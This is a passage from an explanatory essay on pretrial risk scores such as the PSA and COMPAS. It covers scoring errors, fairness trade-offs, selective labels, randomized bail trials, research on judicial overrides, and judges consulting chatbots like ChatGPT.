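new violent arrest: 2 + 1 + 1 = 4

The first two totals then become scores from 1 to 6.

| Final score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-court points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| New-arrest points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

Daniel scores 4 for the risk of missing court and 5 for the risk of a new arrest. The third total produces only a yes or no, called the violence flag, and four points is the minimum for a yes.

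The PSA itself makes no recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* tells each court system to write its own table matching scores to release conditions. These tables differ so much that the same scores could lead to release in one place and detention in another. In Multnomah County, Oregon, the most intensive recommendation is a weekly phone call and possibly a monthly visit, and judges do not use the scores to decide whether to detain anyone, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026). In San Francisco in 2017, the highest zone of the local table meant no release.

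### Wrong data

Suppose the pending shoplifting charge belongs to someone else with Daniel's name. Without that charge, his new-arrest points would fall from seven to four, lowering his new-arrest score from 5 to 3, and he would lose the violence flag. He would have three missed-court points, which still convert to a score of 4.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff from calculating scores by hand, to avoid human error. Automatic scoring prevents arithmetic errors but not errors in reading a criminal history. The document also requires each report to show the nine factors, so that a reader can compare them with the record.

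On 11 July 2017, San Francisco judge Sharon Reardon followed a PSA-based recommendation and released Lamonte Mims, a 19-year-old facing a gun charge, on condition that he check in regularly. Five days later, a robber shot dead Edward French, a 71-year-old film scout. Prosecutors accused Mims of robbing French while a second suspect fired the gun, and both pleaded not guilty. According to KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017), the head of the non-profit that prepared the scores said someone had miscounted the days Mims had previously spent in jail. She promised to retrain staff on the different ways jail sentences appear in criminal records.

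KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* found that Mims should have received two more points for a previous incarceration. The published weights assign two new-arrest points for a previous incarceration, which raises the new-arrest score by one level unless it is already 6. The extra points would have changed Mims's recommendation from release with conditions to no release.

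The prosecutor did not catch the mistake and told the judge that the assessment appeared to take account of everything in his file. The judge should also have had the criminal record. A correct score might not have kept Mims in jail, since the recommendation was not binding. A spokesman for the district attorney said the calculations had been inaccurate "on many occasions" but gave no error rate.

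Staff can also follow every rule and still produce a misleading entry. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) requires staff to count a missed hearing even if the person says they were in hospital, or if nobody can show that the summons arrived. Staff may tell the judge about the hospital, but the points stay. If a defendant has two cases listed on the same morning and misses court, staff must count two failures. If that had happened to Daniel, his missed-court points would have risen from four to six and his score from 4 to 5.

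The rule on incarceration can be just as arbitrary. A single 14-day sentence counts even if the defendant served it on weekends or got out early, but several shorter sentences don't, even if they total more than 14 days.

### An arrest is not a crime

The PSA's second score estimates the chance of a new arrest as a stand-in for the chance of a new crime. This measure counts an innocent person whom police arrest as a failure and a burglar who isn't caught as a success.

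Suppose 20% of released people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence. Police catch half the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, so the recorded rates are 10% and 5%. A tool trained on these records would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. The PSA doesn't use addresses, but convictions and pending charges also depend partly on where police look. Testing the tool against later arrests would not reveal the problem, because those arrests would be skewed in the same way.

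The measure also varies from place to place. The scoring manual counts a citation as a new arrest if the offence could lead to jail, but Multnomah County's researchers counted only new jail bookings. A missed court date counts only if the court responded, for example by issuing a warrant, so a defendant's record looks better if the judge lets an absence pass.

Which offences count as violent depends on local decisions. In Multnomah County, a group that included judges, lawyers on both sides and victims' advocates chose the list. It contains murder and assault, but also hazing and abandoning a child. A defendant could gain two points towards the violence flag because the group put an offence on that list.

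### Where the threshold comes from

Researchers can measure how often people with each score miss court or face a new arrest. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg did this in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2025) for 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. Lovins and Magnuson studied 7,077 people, most of them men, whose cases in Multnomah County had closed.

| Score | Missed court, Multnomah | Missed court, New Mexico | New arrest, Multnomah | New arrest, New Mexico |
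|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 16.8% | 15.7% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 27.2% | 19.1% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 35.3% | 36.7% | 25.9% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 50.0% | 30.1% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 43.2% | 51.5% | 32.4% | 40.4% |

The rates generally rise with the score, so the PSA does sort people by risk, but the table doesn't show at which score a court should detain someone. Even at the highest new-arrest score, most people had no new arrest. Under the threshold explained earlier, a 32.4% risk justifies detention only if a wrongful detention does less than about half as much harm as a wrongful release. That is a judgement about harm, and it can't be derived from the PSA's research. A printout that puts a validated score beside a red zone can make the zone look like a research finding too.

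In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) examined this choice using early data from Dane County. They concluded that the risk score's recommendations might be harsher than necessary unless the county considered missed hearings and new crimes very harmful. They could not determine from their calculation how harmful those events are.

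Judges see the violence flag as a yes or no instead of a number, so they cannot see its threshold. In New Mexico, 87.3% of flagged people had no new violent arrest. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of the 485 flagged people were booked for a new violent offence, compared with 5.8% of the 6,592 others. Because few people were flagged, the flag identified only about one in nine of those booked for violence (about 49 of 431). The county had already decided not to show the flag to judges, and Lovins and Magnuson supported that decision.

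### From a group to one person

With a new-arrest score of 5, Daniel belongs to a group in which about 30% of people in Multnomah County were booked again. Lovins and Magnuson warn that the tool does not give an actual probability for any single person, so it would be a mistake to tell the judge that Daniel has a 30% chance of a new arrest. The group contains people with very different prospects, and the formula cannot separate them. It might include someone who has just started a job and moved back in with his parents, along with someone who has lost his home.

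Daniel also belongs to many groups, each with a different rate. A woman in Multnomah County might have a missed-court score of 4. Among everyone with that score, 35.3% missed court, but the rate was 43.1% for women and 33.0% for men. The women's rate seems more precise for her, but she might also be older than most women in the group, or have a lawyer who sends reminders. Each added detail makes the group more like her but leaves fewer people from whom to estimate a rate.

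Group rates can still be useful, because a judge has to predict somehow, and a guess based on a few memorable defendants may be worse. The court makes an error when it treats the rate as something it has discovered about the defendant. It would be more accurate to say that about 30 in 100 people with this score had a new booking, and that the judge should ask how Daniel differs from them.

### The COMPAS dispute

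In 2016, Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, an American news organisation, published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. They followed more than 7,000 people for two years. Among those with no new offence on record, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, nearly twice the rate for white defendants (23.5%).

Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong comparison. Among people with a medium or high score, about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. A judge could therefore draw roughly the same conclusion from the label whatever the defendant's race.

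Both sets of figures were broadly correct. They differed because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants, at about 51% compared with 39%.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 100 would miss court if released and 900 would not. A tool that flags 60% of those who would miss court and 20% of those who would not flags 60 people correctly and 180 incorrectly. Only 25% of the 240 flagged people would miss court. If a judge detained everyone with a flag, 180 of the people detained would be false positives, meaning they would have come to court if released.

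In a second group of 1,000 people, 20% would miss court. The same tool flags 120 of those 200 people and 160 of the other 800, so 120 of the 280 flagged people, or 43%, would miss court. The tool has the same error rates in both groups, but a flagged person's chance of missing court differs between them.

The tool could be changed so that 25% of the people it flagged in the second group would miss court, as in the first. If it still flagged 120 of the 200 who would miss court, it would need to flag 480 people. That would include 360 of the 800 who would attend, so its false-positive rate would rise from 20% to 45%.

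| | Would miss court | People flagged | Flagged people who would miss court | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10% | 240 | 60 (25%) | 20% |
| Second group, same error rates | 20% | 280 | 120 (43%) | 20% |
| Second group, same meaning of a flag | 20% | 480 | 120 (25%) | 45% |

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) set out the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. Let p be the event rate, t the share of future events that the tool flags, v the share of flagged people who have the event, and f the false-positive rate. Then:

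f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

Suppose a tool's flags are correct equally often in two groups, and the tool flags the same share of the people in each group who would not comply with their release conditions. If noncompliance is more common in one group, the tool will wrongly flag a larger share of the people in that group who would comply. The only exceptions are when every flag is correct or the tool catches no one.

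Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for graded scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They set three conditions for fairness. A given score should mean the same risk in each group. People who go on to have the predicted event should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal event rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

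Better software cannot remove this conflict unless it predicts perfectly, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Judges need a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while defendants who would have attended court have more reason to care about the false-positive rate. Defenders of COMPAS can argue that a group with more high-risk members will also have more people just above any fixed threshold, so its false-positive rate will be higher even if the tool treats equally risky people alike. This argument is a good answer to a charge of deliberate bias, but it doesn't reduce the number of people detained unnecessarily, and it depends on the recorded event rates being accurate. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in event rates comes from policing.

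The same arithmetic explains why violence flags are so often wrong. In Dane County's early data, about 28% of people were arrested again, but only about 6% were arrested for a violent offense. At that 6% rate, the tool in the example would flag 36 people correctly and 188 incorrectly, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong.

### Results by race and sex

Studies that test a tool on local cases, called validations, usually report a number called the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counted as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1.

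| Group | Missed court, Multnomah | New arrest, Multnomah | Missed court, New Mexico | New arrest, New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.639 | 0.666 | 0.703 | 0.672 |
| Women | 0.619 | 0.626 | 0.730 | 0.663 |
| White | 0.630 | 0.646 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Black | 0.607 | 0.627 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hispanic | 0.635 | 0.677 | Not tested | Not tested |

The differences between groups are small, and all the figures are modest. Lovins and Magnuson call the 0.607 for Black defendants acceptable, but it would be poor on the scale that Severson and colleagues use. The New Mexico researchers could not test the PSA by race because 64.6% of their records lacked usable race data.

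Two groups can have similar AUCs but different rates of missed court at the same score, because AUC only measures how well the tool ranks people within each group. In Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson found no statistical difference in predictive accuracy between the sexes, but women missed court more often than men at every score. Women with the lowest score, 1, missed court in 21.3% of cases, compared with 12.7% for men. The women's rate was closer to the 25.0% for men one level higher. A judge who assumed that a score of 1 meant the same for both sexes would underestimate the women's rate.

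The violence flag did worse in Multnomah County, where 16.8% of the Black people and 6.6% of the white people it flagged were booked for a new violent offence. The published counts imply false-positive rates of about 12% for Black people and 8% for white people. The flag therefore differed between the two groups in both predictive value and false-positive rate, though the comparison rests on only about 50 flagged people who were booked for violence.

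Broader studies are more favourable. *Testing predictive biases at the intersection of race-ethnicity and sex* (Labrecque, Dawes and colleagues, 2024) compared Black, Hispanic and white men and women at several sites and found that the PSA predicted all three outcomes consistently across the six groups. NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) concludes that most studies of pretrial tools found no bias or disparities, though NAPSA has an interest in that conclusion because it represents the agencies that use these tools.

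Local results still matter because the PSA's accuracy can vary by place. In Multnomah County, it was weaker for felonies than for misdemeanours, with felony AUCs of 0.587 for missed court and 0.592 for new arrests. That is a serious limitation if a court uses the scores to decide on detention, since the defendants it considers detaining are usually charged with felonies. Yet the New Mexico study covered only felonies and got better results, so the weakness may come from local court practice or records. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) advised the county to limit its use of the missed-court score. California requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*.

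### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A validation study can test a risk score only against the outcomes of people the court released, since no one can observe what detained people would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier release decisions determine who has a recorded outcome, or label.

Suppose 1,000 people have the highest risk score. Judges release the 600 who seem most reliable, perhaps because a relative came to court to support them, and 25% of them are arrested again. The other 400 stay in jail. If half of those 400 would have been arrested again had they been released, the true rate for the whole group is 35%, but a validation study based only on the released people would find 25%. A court that used 25% as the risk for everyone with that score would underestimate the danger of releasing the people it had been detaining.

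The error could also run the other way if judges misread defendants and jail the more reliable ones, because the released group would then look riskier than defendants as a whole. Cash bail adds another distortion because it makes release depend partly on wealth. Researchers cannot tell from the data on released people which of these is happening.

Severson and colleagues say they excluded people who stayed in custody throughout, but their table lists only 83.4% of the sample as released before trial. If the others were in jail, they had little chance to miss court or commit a new offence, and counting them as successes would make the risks look too low. Lovins and Magnuson list three conditions for including a case, and release is not one of them, so the same problem could affect the Oregon figures.

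Supervision also changes the outcome researchers are trying to predict. If a high score leads to reminders and check-ins that work, more high scorers will attend court, and the tool will appear less accurate. After adjusting for supervision and other factors, Severson and colleagues still found that the odds of attending were about 25% lower with each extra level on the missed-court score.

Economists have studied jail and foster care by comparing strict and lenient decision-makers, and the same method can fill in part of the missing data. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar cases. The strict judge releases 700 people, of whom 126 are arrested again. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 198 are arrested again. The lenient judge released 200 more people, and 72 more were rearrested, which suggests a rearrest rate of 36% among people whom only that judge would release. This estimate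 rests on the same kind of assumptions as the jail and foster care studies, and it doesn't cover the remaining 100 people, whom neither judge would release.

### Scores for reports about children

Some child protection agencies also use risk scores, but at an earlier stage than a custody ruling. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in 2016, helps hotline staff decide whether to investigate a report about a child. It uses county records about the people named in the report to produce a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the estimated chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. The county's pretrial tool is separate, and NAPSA lists disparities by race and sex in that tool's predictions of missed court dates.

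The county's stated policy is to use the family score only for hotline screening, so a judge deciding whether to remove a child is not supposed to see it. The score can still affect the case indirectly, because a high score may prompt an investigation that would not otherwise have happened, and the investigator's report may then go to court.

Foster care placement is an even weaker stand-in for harm than arrest is for crime, since it depends on decisions by the agency and the court. If social workers have been too quick to remove children from poor families, a tool that predicts removals will rate similar families as high risk. Selective labels are a problem here too, because an agency that never investigates a report may never learn whether the child was in danger.

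The best-known evaluations cover the tool's early years. In a 2019 evaluation for the county, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince found that accuracy improved moderately for children whose reports staff chose to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the score alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families were investigated. The gap under the staff's actual decisions was 9%.

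The Allegheny tool has also had input errors. For a time, a technical fault caused it to display some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

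## Whether judges decide better with AI input

The Allegheny staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, which seems to support a common defence of AI in court, that a human makes the decision and so will catch the error. This defence holds only if the judge examines the AI input, can recognise an error in it, has time to do so, and is willing to depart from the input. If each of these four conditions held 80% of the time when the ones before it held, the judge would stop only 41% of errors (0.8⁴).

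### What a judge has to do to catch an error

Judges may use less of a case file than they think. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a 1975 bail study in which judges claimed to weigh the charges, the person's record, employment and local ties, but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described how 75.5% of the participants decided. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) discusses this British research, which models bail decisions as "fast and frugal trees", short chains of yes-or-no questions in which one answer can decide the case. If judges decide this way, they will probably repeat any error in the prosecutor's recommendation, while errors in minor details will do little harm.

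A judge can recognise an invented case by looking it up, but can't do the same with a police report that falsely says someone smelled of alcohol. Judges also have little time to check for errors, as hearings in Dane County lasted three to seven minutes. Even a judge who knows about an error may keep it, as in *H. C. v. Contreras*, where the mother's lawyer had already pointed out the mistakes.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the same claim would get from another source. Its opposite, selective disregard, is the tendency to ignore the output in some cases for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. For example, a judge might follow a risk score when it confirms a first impression and dismiss it otherwise. A judge who often disagrees with an algorithm therefore may not be checking its output carefully.

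### The Dane County trial

The best evidence on bail comes from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues explain that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. Judges received a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind the scores only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into because only the employee knew which number was next.

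Ben-Michael and colleagues, who call the county's commissioners judges, analysed 1,891 first arrests. They left out later arrests of the same people to reduce the risk that one case would affect another. Ben-Michael and colleagues give these counts for the two groups:

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
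| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

When the judge had not seen the PSA printout, the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in just over 30% of cases. With the printout, it differed in 24.5% of cases, so seeing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge imposed cash bail about equally often in both groups (25.2% and 25.6%), so the printout changed which people had to pay more than it changed how many did.

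To find out whether these changes were improvements, the researchers needed to count two kinds of error. A false negative here is a signature bond followed by a new arrest, which anyone can count. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond, and nobody can observe that. This is the selective labels problem again, but randomization offers a way round it. Because chance formed the two groups, each should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Call this share g. Each of those people receives either a signature bond, in which case the good outcome is visible (a true negative), or cash bail (a false positive):

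g = true negatives + false positives

Nobody knows g, the combined share of true negatives and false positives, but it is the same with and without the printout. If true negatives rise by two points, false positives must fall by two points. Researchers can therefore measure the change in the error rate without knowing the rate.

The outcome counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data show how this works.

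| Share of all cases in the group | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4% | 53.1% |

With the printout, false negatives fell by about one percentage point and false positives by 0.7 points, so the judge's total error rate fell by slightly under two points. In this simple calculation, however, chance could move the result by about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method that also adjusted for age, sex, race and criminal history. They found no significant change in either kind of error, for the whole sample or for men, women, white people or non-white people. The trial therefore found no improvement in accuracy, though it could have missed a small one.

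### Letting the algorithm decide

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had decided every case. No group in the trial worked this way, so they could only calculate a range. When the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researchers considered the best and worst possibilities for the PSA. They concluded that following the PSA's recommendations would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

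Much of this difference may come from the county's table rather than the PSA's ability to rank people. The table recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, but the judge imposed it in only about 25%. Requiring cash bail in more cases will usually produce more false positives, even if the PSA ranks people well.

The comparison also depends on c, which is again the harm of a false positive relative to that of a false negative. For new arrests, the judge clearly did better than the PSA when c was at least 1.78. Below that value, it was unclear from the data which was better. The PSA did not clearly do better at any value between 0.01 and 100.

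The researchers ran the same test on Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They gave it the facts that the PSA uses and asked whether to impose cash bail or release the person. Llama 3 also produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge in every group by race and sex, with generally no significant difference in false negatives. This is weak evidence about current language models, which are much stronger, and Llama 3 lacked the police affidavit and lawyers' arguments that the judge had. But a court would be unwise to assume that a model must be more lenient than a judge, or better at weighing the same facts.

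### Limits of the trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial and described their results as an illustration of their method. The trial took place in one county, where judges already released most people without cash bail. It also measured cash bail instead of detention, so an unnecessary bail order would count as a false positive whether the person paid $300 and went home the same day or spent two months in jail because they couldn't pay.

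The method assumes that the printout affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which may not always have been true. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man accused of punching his fiancée, who had other pending charges and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300. The commissioner called it "a close call" and told the courtroom he would order a signature bond and go along with the PSA. A defendant who hears this may behave differently because he knows his score was favourable. A few such remarks would probably not change the overall result much, but the example shows how the printout could settle a close case.

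A judge who sees scores in alternate cases may start to guess them in the rest. This would make decisions with and without scores more alike and hide part of the PSA's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) criticises experiments that treat a judge's readiness to follow an algorithm as fixed, because the experiment's design may change it. A judge might, for example, rely on scores more when they come with every case.

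### The final results and a second trial

The trial's final results appeared in January 2024, before the *PNAS* paper that analysed the interim data. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported that the PSA had modestly changed decisions in the direction of its recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45% received signature bonds when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the PSA group had a new arrest or similar offence on record, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or racial fairness either.

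Griffin and colleagues offered two explanations as their best guesses. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, where people with different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have made little difference to how people behaved. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on one type of bail but not on another.

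If the second explanation is right, even a perfect prediction of risk might not have reduced new arrests. Suppose one defendant has a 40% chance of missing court whether or not he pays bail. Another has a 20% chance if he doesn't pay bail and a 5% chance if he does. The first has the higher risk, but bail lowers only the second defendant's risk. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes tools that account for what would happen under each available decision, whereas a conventional risk score predicts only what would happen without intervention.

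Judges' decisions could have improved even though arrest rates did not change. A judge who stopped requiring cash bail when it was unnecessary would make fewer errors without changing the number of new arrests. The error-rate analysis addresses this possibility, but only with the interim data. The final summary reports outcomes instead of error rates.

The county did not wait for any of these results. In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* acknowledges that the tool did not bring the improvements the county had hoped for, but notes that the study found no harm.

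A second trial, in four Utah counties, suggests that the effect of a score depends on what judges would do without it. *Triage Score* reports on 9,855 first-arrest cases from the trial. Utah judges made the first bail decision online, without a hearing. They had the charges, an officer's sworn account, which ran a paragraph or two, any criminal records they chose to look up and, in randomly selected cases, the PSA. Neither the defendant nor a lawyer could point out a mistake before the judge decided.

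Judges in Utah were harsher than the PSA's recommendations, whereas the judge in Dane County was more lenient. The published percentages imply that when the PSA recommended release without cash bail, Utah judges ordered it in about 20% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 28% if they had. Seeing the recommendation made them more lenient, but they still rejected most recommendations for release, which is hard to describe as automation bias. It might be selective disregard, or the judges might have had good reasons, since the raw figures do not show what would have happened if the people denied release without cash bail had been granted it.

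### Evidence that judges predict badly

The best case for algorithms comes from research in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they compared strict and lenient judges, and they tried several assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed.

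According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no change in crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

The gains were possible because strict judges drew the extra people they jailed from across the whole range of risk, rather than only from the riskiest. Suppose a strict judge jails 100 people whom a lenient judge would release. If their average risk of missing court is 20%, jailing them prevents about 20 missed court dates. Jailing 100 people with an average risk of 45% instead would prevent about 45.

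Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it followed their usual practice consistently.

Economist Ashesh Rambachan examined 758,027 New York City decisions to test whether judges' priorities could explain them. A judge may reasonably care more about unnecessary detention than missed court dates, or the reverse. But if the judge detains people with a 15% risk and releases similar people with a 40% risk, neither priority explains the pattern. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. Because this is a share of judges, it doesn't measure how many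 decisions were wrong or how much more accurate algorithms would be.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in Rambachan's study, using an algorithm where judges made systematic mistakes improved outcomes, but using it for all decisions had mixed effects that depended on the policymaker's goals. These results do not support replacing every judge.

The New York findings can be true even though the PSA did not help in Dane County. The New York algorithm was more complex than the PSA's points table, and the simulation used the algorithm's own threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues measured what a court could gain by following an algorithm, whereas judges in the Dane County trial could ignore the PSA. A tool that predicts better than judges will not improve their rulings if they reject its recommendations in the wrong cases.

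### When judges override the advice

Most judges seem to reject the algorithm's recommendations in the wrong cases, at least in one American city. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them would have done as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

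Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain what may separate the two groups. The better judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges seemed to know which parts mattered. The study covered 62 judges, and only about six were in the better group. A court could not easily identify such judges in advance.

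Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In cases that could have gone either way, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. She suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, since they could point to it if someone they released then committed a violent crime. On this account, a recommendation can sway judges even if they don't trust the algorithm or learn anything from it. This differs from automation bias, but it could also lead judges to follow mistaken recommendations, which offer the same protection as correct ones.

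Albright's estimate could be consistent with the 5.6-point change in Dane County, although it looks much larger. Suppose a third of cases are close, and judges are lenient in half of those. A 35% increase would raise the lenient share of close cases from 50% to 67.5%, which is about six points when averaged over all cases.

The influence of risk scores on judges can also fade. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises their findings. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The programme did not produce the expected gains in public safety.

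The leniency towards young people shows how hard it is to judge an override. If the only aim is to prevent crime, ignoring a young person's high score looks like a mistake. But a judge may think that young people are less to blame or more likely to change, and a sentence can properly reflect that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in the same study also gave Black defendants longer sentences relative to the algorithm's advice, which is harder to defend.

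Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research on risk scores does not show over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias. Their conclusion is fair for scores, but the research offers little evidence about AI-written text. A judge can compare a high score with the person in court but has nothing to compare with a false sentence in a police report. Accepting a well-written draft order also saves the judge work. None of these trials tested whether judges notice planted errors, and a judge who often disagrees with a score may not notice that its inputs include someone else's conviction.

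### Judges who consult chatbots

In March 2023, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court in India refused bail to a man accused of taking part in a fatal assault. His order in *Jaswinder Singh v. State of Punjab* quoted ChatGPT's answer to a question about the law on bail when attackers have acted with cruelty. He wrote that he had used the answer only to give a broader picture of bail law and that quoting it was not a comment on the merits of the case.

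The order does not show that ChatGPT changed the result. But the question assumed that the attack was cruel, when the accused had not been convicted. An answer based on that assumption will explain why cruelty counts against bail, and may make the allegation look more settled than it is. The defence lawyer also had no chance to challenge the answer, because it first appeared in the ruling.

The quotation at least made the use of ChatGPT visible. A judge who reads a chatbot's answer and then writes in their own words may leave no trace of it. An appeal court could find an invented case in the ruling, but it would not know that a chatbot's summary had shaped how the judge saw the facts.

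Judges who ask an AI tool only questions they could already answer in general terms can recognise a bad answer, but they learn little from it. A magistrate who asks about an unfamiliar point during a hearing has more to gain but is less able to spot a mistake.

The Llama 3 test is a poor guide to these uses, because Llama 3 had to choose between two outcomes from a short list of facts. Judges are more likely to ask a chatbot to explain the law or summarise a file. To test that use, researchers could give judges the same bail file with and without a chatbot's summary, plant errors in some of the summaries and count how many errors the judges carried into their decisions. A similar test with a custody file could show whether judges repeat a false fact.

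### Whether courts should allow it

The argument for allowing AI input starts from the fact that human judges are inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges even though courts had assigned the cases at random. Some judges also seemed less likely to grant a case after granting several others, as if a run of similar rulings had to end. A defendant's freedom should not depend on which judge was on duty or how that judge ruled in the previous case, and a formula removes both influences.

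A formula also repeats its mistakes. If a county's table gives too much weight to missed court dates, the error affects every defendant with the same record, whereas one judge's misunderstanding of missed dates affects only that judge's cases. Consistency is therefore most valuable when someone has tested the formula locally and can correct it.

Opponents of AI input care about more than accuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* explains that people may value an individual decision by a human for moral reasons and see it as more legitimate than a rule. It also gives a practical reason for keeping a judge in charge: someone must be able to override the algorithm when its data are wrong or the case is unusual. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist and critic of such tools, told Courthouse News that whom to jail is a political and philosophical question and that an algorithm is "the opposite of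 a conversation."

Supporters of these tools can reply that judges are opaque too. If a judge claims to weigh many factors but follows the prosecutor's recommendation, the stated reasons do not explain the decision. By contrast, anyone can inspect the PSA's weights, and a county can debate in public where to set its thresholds. This is a good defense of a published points table like the PSA, but it does not help a defendant whose risk score comes from a secret formula or a parent whose judge relied on a chatbot's summary.

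The evidence also weakens the claim that individual judgment protects defendants from a bad score. Most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues made worse decisions by overriding the algorithm. But a rule against overrides would have stopped the better judges from using what they knew, left nobody to correct a wrong record, and made it harder to say who was responsible for a mistaken detention.

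The argument from consistency is weaker in custody cases. Judges could use a chatbot to reach more uniform decisions about children, but nobody could check those decisions against a later event, as researchers can check bail decisions against missed court dates. Accountability matters more in custody cases, because the written reasons are often the main thing a parent can challenge. If a judge signs a chatbot's explanation of why a child should live with one parent, the other parent may spend months appealing against reasons the judge never had.

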